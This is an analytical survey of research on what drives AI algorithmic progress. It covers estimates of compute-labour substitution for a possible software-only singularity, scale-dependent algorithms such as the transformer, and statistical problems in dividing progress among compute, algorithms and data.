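They wanted to know whether a software-only singularity is possible. In their model, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, who then find better algorithms. The condition for runaway acceleration depends on σ:

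- If σ is above 1, λ/β must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − w) × λ/β must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the acceleration. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a λ/β of about 0.95. That is near the threshold if σ is above 1, but in the Cobb-Douglas case it falls to about 0.3.

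Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with a regression:

log(experiment compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to staff and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. The estimate across 27 company-years was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appeared to be strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its leading models, instead of by FLOP, because researchers who work on larger models may need larger experiments. They calculated this number by dividing experiment compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional labour is useless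 without additional experiments.

The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes half as expensive and the largest training run uses ten times as many, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much. Companies devoted a larger share of their spending to compute. If the price of compute is the price of a FLOP, compute became cheaper, and the larger share is consistent with compute being a substitute for labour. But the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages, and by that measure the larger share is consistent with compute being a complement.

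The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, even though they want to measure its effect. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's R² of 0.98 is little evidence in its favour. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

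The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 makes compute and labour complements, with a hard limit on what labour can achieve alone. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. It changed σ a great deal, which slightly favours the second version.

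### The case for each side

People who expect compute to limit research can accept that labour will become abundant. If a developer suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers, they would produce far more ideas than it had the chips to test. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, although a simple law of motion allows it. As long as leading models keep growing, a realistic test also needs more compute every year.

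Early results with AI agents show that adding labour can stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly, and each 1% speed-up cost an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' budgets also paid for experiments, so the agents may have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute.

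The opposing case is that better researchers get more from each experiment. They can reject weak ideas without testing them, stop failing runs early and design small experiments that predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a factor for this last skill. If a training run one-thousandth the size of a leading model's predicts the full-scale result, the same chips can run a thousand useful experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu treat the factor as fixed, so it has no effect on σ. But if more or better researchers can raise it, they can get more useful experiments from the same chips, and compute limits progress much less rigidly.

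Spending over the past decade is also evidence against a strict limit measured in FLOP. Developers' compute has grown far faster than their staff. If the two were strong complements, companies would by now have more chips than their researchers could use, and would spend most of their research budgets on people. OpenAI instead spends more on compute. This objection does not apply to a limit on the number of large experiments, because that number has grown much more slowly than total compute, if at all.

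The evidence therefore supports a fairly high research exponent for small changes, probably between 0.5 and 0.9 at OpenAI, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve algorithms by five orders of magnitude in a year. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his simulations of self-accelerating AI research, so his results apply only if experiment compute doesn't limit progress.

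### Evidence that would decide

In the most direct test, a developer would give its research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive, and suggest using AI agents as the labour or surveying research managers instead. The managers would estimate how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

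A survey like this could estimate the research exponent but would provide little information about σ. With w at 2/3, doubling labour alone raises research input by 26% if σ is 1 and by 20% if σ is 0.5, and no manager can judge progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Multiplying labour by 100 raises research input 4.6-fold if σ is 1 and 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5, a difference an experiment could easily detect. AI agents are the only practical way to increase labour that much, though the result would apply to human researchers only if the agents were about as good at choosing experiments.

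Annual figures for experiment compute would also help, because Whitfill and Wu could replace the one-third they assumed with real data. Another useful test would check how often the results of small experiments hold in large ones, and whether better researchers predict this more accurately. Ho and Whitfill recommend scaling experiments of this kind, but testing ideas at the scale of a leading model takes as much compute as training such a model, so only a few companies could do it.

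## Algorithms whose benefit grows with compute

Some algorithmic improvements save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs, so no single multiplier describes them. Once forecasters allow for this, algorithms on their own explain less of past progress, and it is harder to predict how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

### From a multiplier to a function

The remedy is to replace the single compute-equivalent gain with a function of training compute, C:

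f(C) = (compute the old method needs to match the new method's result at C) / C

If f(C) is the same at every C, the improvement is scale-independent, and the old and new scaling curves are parallel. If f(C) changes with C, usually rising as C grows, the improvement is scale-dependent.

Suppose two methods have the same error at 10²² FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 10% with the old method and by 15% with the new one. The curves then move apart:

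| Training compute | Error, old method | Error, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.81 | 0.72 | 12 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.73 | 0.61 | 42 |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10²² FLOP would see no reason to adopt it. A researcher who tested it at 10²³ FLOP and assumed the gain was constant would underestimate its value at 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 12.

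When both errors follow power laws, with exponent p for the old method and q for the new one, the gain is a power law too:

f(C) = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and a single multiplier describes the gain at every level of compute. Here q/p is 1.54, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.54, or about 3.5.

### The transformer's growing lead

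In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023. Their November 2026 revision changed most of the headline numbers.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much worse the model performs. They used a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. AdamW, the usual modern rule for adjusting parameters during training, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler rule. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The largest of these reductions, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a steady range. Changes to the training schedule made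 a difference of less than 5%.

Before the transformer, the LSTM was the leading design for language models. It reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The separate gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer, multiply to 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM directly with the modern transformer, they found a gain of only 7.9. They think the parts of a modern model suit each other, so an old part does more harm there than it did in the model it came from. The size of this discrepancy is uncertain. The separate gains from the four changes between their early transformer and the modern one multiply to 3.55, but the measured total is 1.33 if they compare fitted curves and 2.7 if they compare individual training runs.

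None of this comes close to 22,000, so they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's error above an estimated minimum fell with compute C as C^(−0.093), while the LSTM's fell as C^(−0.067). With those exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4. The early transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later refinements saved roughly the same fraction of compute at every size tested.

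The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. Under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, developers should increase parameters and training data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the difference gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 7x at 10²³ and about 18x at 10²⁴. The gain comes from correcting a mistake, and it grows because the mistake wasted a larger share of compute as training runs got larger.

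Extrapolating both changes to the compute of 2023 and including the smaller improvements gives a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM, or about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes together contributed about 1,300x, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else multiplied that by less than 3. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many other small improvements may explain the difference.

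Earlier accounts of this work cite larger numbers:

| Version of the paper | Compute of | Total gain over the LSTM | Share from the two scale-dependent changes (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2023 | 6,930x | 89% |
| November 2025 | 2025 | 21,400x | 91% |
| November 2026 | 2023 | 3,360x | 88% |

The 21,400x figure runs to 2025, while Ho and colleagues' similar figure of 22,000x stops at 2023. The total in the first version tripled between those two years, mainly because the same algorithms were run with more compute.

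### Progress depends on the reference

If an algorithm's gain grows with compute, its measured rate of progress depends on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The algorithm stays the same across the series, and only the training compute grows. The models become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs trained to the same performance. Their gain over dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token, is a constant 2x, so by that comparison they improve by 0% a year.

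Both rates are correct, but developers don't benefit from a growing advantage over a design nobody would use. The relevant rate for a forecast is the improvement over the methods developers would otherwise have used, which in 2026 are recent transformers.

The 0% rests on the assumption that the gain from mixture-of-experts models is constant, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20x at 10²⁰. The estimates differ considerably, but if either study is right, the transformer was not the last scale-dependent algorithm, and the models in the example would also show some growth against dense transformers.

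Scale dependence also means that past progress can be divided between compute and algorithms in more than one way, depending on which change comes first. In the invented example, a developer moves from the old method at 10²² FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵, and the error falls from 1.00 to 0.61. If the developer switches methods first, the switch has no effect on the error, and the additional compute accounts for the whole reduction. If the developer adds compute first, the error falls to 0.73, and the switch then lowers it to 0.61.

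This also affects the fixed-algorithm slope. Whitfill and colleagues' test suggested that a better algorithm leaves the slope unchanged, but it compared only transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also found similar slopes for early and modern transformers. A design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM would probably steepen the slope, and a coefficient estimated from today's models would then be too low.

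### How far small experiments reach

The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula, and Meta used almost 200 million times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B. The total of 3,360x depends on the measured curves staying straight far beyond the compute used in the experiments.

They tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain by 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or from 1.8x to 2.6x a year. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, the total ranges from 17x to 2,160,000x, but fixing them also changes the predictions for the models they trained. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so the evidence that they are important is much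 stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, which is negligible next to the difference of 0.026. Poor tuning of the LSTM is a bigger worry. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They searched for a good learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, at many model sizes. They also tried a second layer, which made the LSTM worse. But if other settings also need to change as an LSTM grows, bad settings would make its curve look too flat and exaggerate the transformer's lead. Exponents measured on small models can also mislead, which is partly why Kaplan and colleagues' rule was wrong.

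The choice of data could change the exponents too. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text. Their transformer's exponent agrees with that of one other study, but Chinchilla's developers, using different data and tokenization, measured 0.154. Data is also an important source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, and a claim that the best one saved a factor of 10.

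Their experiments also leave out everything after pre-training, so they provide no direct evidence about reasoning models. Forethought expects the benefit of reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before a developer can reinforce its successes, and small models rarely do. Nobody has measured this cleanly. An algorithm's benefit can also shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, finds that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but eventually hurts large ones. Small tests overstate the benefit of such algorithms at larger scales.

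### Needing compute to use an idea, and needing it to find one

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which do little or even harm at small scale and help much more in large runs. They estimated each innovation's gain using the paper that introduced it. Among the compute-dependent innovations, the estimates were 20x to 50x for the transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. The compute-independent innovations include rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, at about 1.7x each.

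Josephson (2025), summarizing this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, put the compute-dependent share of historical gains at perhaps 99%. Multiplying the estimates and measuring the share on a logarithmic scale gives 86% to 89%, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the transformer dominates both calculations and the ablations showed that multiplying separate gains overstates the total. Some of the estimates are also very rough. The 11x for mixture-of-experts, for example, comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which were trained on different chips and differed in many other methods.

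Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of two sizes and measured the compute-equivalent gain from each method:

| Method | Classification | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
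| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The two independent methods plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention does the same calculation faster, so by itself it saves time without saving operations.

These experiments are too limited to support the classification. The compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, but they only approached the break-even value of 1, and two model sizes are too few to show whether they would exceed it. The gain from the bundle classed as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it did vary with compute. Developers use multi-query attention mainly to make a trained model run faster and use less memory, which a test of training efficiency doesn't measure. Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models or compare the transformer with an older design,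 although these changes have the largest estimated gains.

One reported gain also conflicts with their own definition, which compares how many steps each method takes to reach the unmodified model's final error. At the larger size, sparse attention reached an error of 3.42, well below the unmodified model's 3.54. It must have matched that model before training ended, so its gain should be at least 1, but they report 0.96.

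For forecasters, it matters more whether researchers need a lot of compute to discover scale-dependent algorithms. Josephson argues that they do, and that this makes runaway progress from software alone less likely. But small experiments can reveal the promise of an algorithm that is most useful in large runs. By Barnett's count, the experiments that introduced the transformer took very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's steeper curve in three days on eight old chips. They knew what to look for, which made their task far easier than discovery, but their result shows that researchers can sometimes detect a growing advantage by testing at several small sizes instead of one.

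Davidson made a similar objection, and Josephson replied that a small experiment at a leading developer may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a lot of compute by historical standards, but a tiny fraction of what these companies own. Scale dependence therefore means that experiments need more compute, but how much more depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from them. A method that performs well only above some compute threshold would be much harder to find than one whose performance improves faster with compute at every scale.

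### If training compute stops growing

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes an extreme case:

capability = min(A, C) × C

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute, in suitable units. As long as A is below C, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches C, further improvements have no effect until the developer gets more compute. With C fixed at 10, for example, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing. With A at 1,000, doubling compute would quadruple capability. A forecaster who assumed that compute and algorithms always have equal effects would then greatly overestimate the effect of better algorithms and underestimate the effect of more compute.

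Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a hard limit, but the formula shows why past progress may not continue if compute is fixed. Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates to calculate how much slower past progress would have been with fixed compute. From 2017 to 2025, the gain over the LSTM reached 21,400x at the compute of leading models, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155x, doubling about every 13 months. Even this slower rate is an optimistic basis for forecasts, since nearly all of the 155x came from the switch to the transformer.

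These numbers do not show what would happen if developers stopped at today's scale. Forethought points out that larger runs may make available algorithms that nobody could have tested before. Researchers have explored methods for 10¹⁸ FLOP thoroughly, while only a few companies have been able to try ideas at 10²⁶, so there may be more left to find at the larger scale. The case for slower progress depends on future algorithms resembling past ones, and scale dependence is a reason to doubt that they will.

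Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms for large runs because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have ten times more compute in two years has little reason to search for methods that help only at its present scale. If its compute stopped growing, it would look for different improvements. Economists call this directed technical change. On this view, the historical record understates what developers could achieve with fixed compute, because it reflects what they were looking for.

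Some evidence supports them. They report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5x a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and enthusiasts have competed to train models like it as quickly as possible, so progress at a small, fixed scale can be fast when people work on it. Training time is an imperfect measure, though, because faster chips also reduce it. Many of the methods may also have come from companies training much larger models, and a general halt in compute growth would cut off that source.

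### How much scale dependence inflates measured progress

Scale dependence also affects forecasts of a software-only singularity. Many of these forecasts depend on whether λ/β, the return to research, exceeds 1. Forecasters estimate this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If part of the measured efficiency growth came from increasing compute, the estimated return is too high.

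In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this bias exists but argues that it is small. His example is a hypothetical company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3x. To find the gain at fixed compute, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5x.

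The bias is small because the company compares each model with its recent predecessor. If it had compared them with an algorithm from ten years ago, all the growth in compute since then would have inflated the result, as it does in comparisons with the LSTM. Measuring more often reduces the bias further, because compute grows less between comparisons. With the same invented numbers, if improvements arrive evenly and the company measures them every quarter, the inflation over a year falls from a third to about 7%.

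Even the annual bias could change whether progress is predicted to accelerate. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5x is 24% smaller than one of 3.3x, so an estimated return of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, from above the threshold for acceleration to below it. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their progress. He thinks rumours of 10x a year come from comparisons like the one in his example, but no company has published the calculation. His argument doesn't resolve the problem with estimates such as Ho and colleagues' of 2024, which fit one equation to models from more than a decade. He asks companies to publish the data needed to check, which would require training models with new algorithms at the previous generation's compute. Those data would correct estimates of past gains, but they would not show which algorithms researchers could find if compute stayed fixed for years.

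Cunningham and colleagues identify another problem for these forecasts. Their calculation requires an estimate of how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They take this estimate from scaling laws, which measure how much capability rises when compute increases, and assume the two effects are equal. If algorithms are scale-dependent, the scaling laws give only the effect of compute. In the extreme case above, a company with too little compute to gain anything from better algorithms would still measure a strong effect from compute.

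### Consequences for limits on compute

Forethought argues that if most algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, a legal limit on training compute would work for longer than expected, and governments would have less need to restrict research as well. To keep the same capability out of reach over three years, the limit would have to fall about 7-fold at the slower rate calculated for 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 27-fold if algorithms improved 3x a year.

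The catch-up studies are a reason not to rely on the lower figure. They hold the result fixed, so growth in compute can't inflate their rates as it inflates a comparison with the LSTM. The median in the MIRI study was still 16x a year. The models in that study also benefited from better data and later stages of training, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

Forethought thinks restricting research would be less effective while training runs keep growing, because larger runs make it easier to notice an algorithm whose advantage increases with compute. In 2017 a badly built transformer might have lost to a well-tuned LSTM, but with today's compute even a poor version would win easily. Delaying the discovery of such an algorithm could also make its arrival more abrupt, because developers would first use it at a scale where it already saved far more compute.

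## Why compute-driven and idea-driven progress are hard to separate

To measure what compute contributes, a forecaster would ideally compare developers who differed only in how much compute they had. Few such comparisons exist. Leading developers' compute, staff and training data all grew over the same years that their algorithms improved, so an analyst can attribute most of the progress to any one of these factors and still fit the historical record.

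### Two explanations of one history

Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Suppose that a model's score depends on its compute and on algorithms that improve steadily:

score = constant + k × log₁₀(compute) + a × years

Here k is the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and a is the number gained each year from better algorithms. If compute grows by exactly the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, just as time does. The data then show how fast the score rises in total, but not how much of the rise belongs to k and how much to a. Real compute grows less evenly, but small departures from the trend help very little, as these invented data show:

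| Year | Compute (first model = 1) | Score | Prediction, mostly compute | Prediction, mostly algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 5 | 116 | 115 | 113 |
| 2 | 13 | 124 | 123 | 125 |
| 3 | 79 | 136 | 139 | 137 |
| 4 | 251 | 150 | 149 | 149 |

The "mostly compute" predictions assume 18 points per tenfold increase in compute and 1.2 points a year from algorithms. The "mostly algorithms" predictions assume 2 points per tenfold increase in compute and 10.8 points a year from algorithms. Compute grows about fourfold a year, so both sets of predictions rise by 12 points a year, with compute accounting for 90% of the rise in the first set and 10% in the second. Both sets have exactly the same total squared error.

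As long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the two versions make the same forecast. If compute stops growing, one predicts 1.2 points a year and the other 10.8.

An ordinary regression on these data estimates k at about 11, with a standard error of about 14. The error is so large because k can be estimated only from the departures of compute from its trend, and the largest departure here is a factor of 1.3. A large model trained early or a small model trained late would reduce this error far more than another model on the trend.

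*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) shows how fragile a real decomposition can be. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did timed tasks with either one of 13 language models or no AI. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8.3%. In a regression on training compute, each tenfold increase was associated with a cut of about 6%. Compute grew about sixfold a year, so Merali attributed 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points to compute and the remaining 3.5 to algorithms. That is a split of 58% to 42%, although the paper's abstract gives 56% to 44%.

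The compute estimate has a p-value of about 0.31, so its standard error is about as large as the estimate. The data are therefore compatible with compute explaining none of the gain or all of it, and Merali acknowledges that the split is uncertain. Merali randomly assigned workers to models, which makes the measured benefit of AI trustworthy, but this doesn't help separate the contributions of compute and algorithms because compute wasn't randomly assigned to the models.

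### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

Including models of many sizes, as Ho and colleagues did with their 231 language models, reduces collinearity. But it introduces another problem, because developers choose each model's size. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' equation makes algorithm quality depend only on the date. It therefore treats a leading company and a university laboratory as having equally good algorithms if they release models in the same month.

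Whitfill simplifies the equation so that prediction error L depends only on the amount of training data D, the date Y and the developer's skill:

ln L = constant − β ln D − δY − βε

β is the benefit of more data, δ is the yearly improvement from algorithms, and ε is how much better this developer's algorithms are than the average at that date. The rate of algorithmic progress is δ/β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they leave it out of the regression.

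Leaving out ε does no harm if it is unrelated to D. But if developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less data, the estimated rate is too high. Economists call this omitted-variable bias, and it can also arise with parameters and with compute as a whole.

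Companies with better algorithms could plausibly train at either a larger or a smaller scale. A company with excellent engineers probably has large datasets as well as good methods. But a company whose algorithms are far ahead may be able to release the best model without an especially large training run, so it has less reason to pay for one.

Whitfill simulated how large the bias could be, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study and invented values for ε. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much skill varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

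Whitfill also found a hint that the bias inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If δ stays the same, using the experimental value lowers the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and δ would not stay the same, because with a larger β, growing datasets account for more of the past improvement and algorithms for less. In the simplified equation, a β of 0.37 would leave nothing for algorithms if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. The two values of β probably differ for other reasons as well. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

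Anson Ho has accepted this objection to his study, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a piece for Epoch AI. The objection also weakens his argument that progress must be fast because several methods agree. Nearly all those methods use models whose developers chose how much compute to use, so the methods could share the same bias.

### Dividing the credit

Even a perfectly estimated equation does not determine what share of past progress came from each factor. Suppose a model classifies 50% of images correctly. More compute alone would raise its accuracy to 60%, a better algorithm alone to 55%, and both together to 80%. An analyst who adds compute first would credit compute with 10 percentage points and the algorithm with 20. An analyst who adds the algorithm first would credit the algorithm with 5 points and compute with 25.

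The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. Here it gives compute 17.5 points and the algorithm 12.5, or 58% and 42%. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to 124 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They fitted an equation for accuracy based on compute, the number of training images and the release date, then used it to divide the improvement between pairs of well-known models. Epoch AI summarises the result as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data, but the shares vary widely between pairs:

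| Earlier model | Later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no growth |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

Giving every order equal weight is a convention, and some orders could not have happened. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which a small version of a modern image transformer did poorly with the compute of a 1989 network. Researchers in 1989 would have had no reason to adopt the transformer before they had more compute. Forecasters also usually care about one particular order. For example, they may want to know what future algorithms would add if compute stayed at its present level.

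Shapley values cannot correct a badly estimated equation either. In the invented data, the effects of compute and algorithms add, so the order in which they are counted makes no difference, but compute's Shapley share is still 90% with one set of coefficients and 10% with the other. Erdil and Besiroglu had a similar problem. Several very different sets of coefficients fitted their data about equally well, so they had to add assumptions about which values were plausible.

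Tracking the least compute needed to reach a given accuracy avoids the equation, but the result again depends on the accuracy chosen. In their data, the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 20 days.

### What company effects can identify

One answer to Whitfill's objection is to estimate each company's skill instead of leaving it out. Mertens and colleagues did this in their study of 809 language models. With s as the score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, their regression is

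ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + residual

The period effect is progress shared by the whole field, the company effect is a company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the residual is whatever is specific to one model. Ten times more compute raises the left side by 0.79, and moving from the first period to the last raises it by 0.69. The shared algorithmic gain is therefore 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5x.

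Company effects explain 14% to 18% of the differences in performance among models, and compute explains about a third. The higher figure for compute, 80% to 90%, applies only to the best models. Between Llama 2 70B in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and the performance score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed an estimated 2.9, which is more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and company effects 0.3, while the unexplained residual fell by 1.3.

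The residual fell because Llama 2 70B scored well above the regression's prediction for a Meta model with its compute and release date, while GPT-4.5 scored somewhat below the prediction for an OpenAI model. OpenAI may have used compute inefficiently in training GPT-4.5. The compute figure may also be wrong, because OpenAI does not publish it and Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, scale was still the largest contributor.

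The results also depend on using one slope for models of every size. Among models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues report a slope of 1.10 for the 61 smaller models and 0.47 for the 61 larger ones. Converting the period effects as before gives a shared algorithmic gain of 1.7x for the smaller models and about 50x for the larger ones. With the larger models' slope, compute would explain about 70% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. These subsamples are small and the coefficients imprecise, but the dominance of compute is less certain than a range of 80% to 90% suggests.

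The slope measures the effect of compute only if larger models have no other advantage or disadvantage over smaller ones from the same company and period. Companies probably violate this condition in both directions. If a company uses its best methods only on its largest model, the slope is too steep. If it trains small models on the outputs of large ones, the small models look efficient and the slope is too flat. A fixed company effect also doesn't account for one company's methods improving faster than its competitors'.

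A company effect doesn't isolate algorithms either, because it includes data and every other lasting advantage. Relative to a small developer, Microsoft's effect is equivalent to having 60 times more compute, while DeepSeek's is equivalent to having only 2.3 times more. Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data (training text written by other models), which probably explains more of the difference than better algorithms do. Finally, Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models. When these were included, progress among the best models depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

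### Better data

Most studies count any progress that compute does not explain as algorithmic. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that this is misleading and that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately.

Patel and Han (2026) measured the data factor in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe.

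The separate gains from the new recipe and the new text multiply to 44x, but replacing both together gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, the new recipe adds just 1.25x for a developer who already has the new text, and the new text adds about 4x for a developer who already has the new recipe. Averaging over the two orders of adoption on a logarithmic scale attributes 72% of the combined gain to the text. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because separate effects for recipe and text explain 88% of the variation in scores, but the combined figure suggests more overlap than that.

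Their result may not hold for leading models, since filtering text helps small training runs most. Patel and Han attribute this to large models having the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. The ranking of datasets also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, which includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 collection of web pages, probably because the benchmarks contain little of that material.

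They also doubt that saved compute is the right measure of a better recipe. Many changes to model design keep very large training runs from failing, so their main benefit is to let developers use more compute. An analyst who looks only at the finished model will record the gain as growth in compute, even though the run would have failed with the older design.

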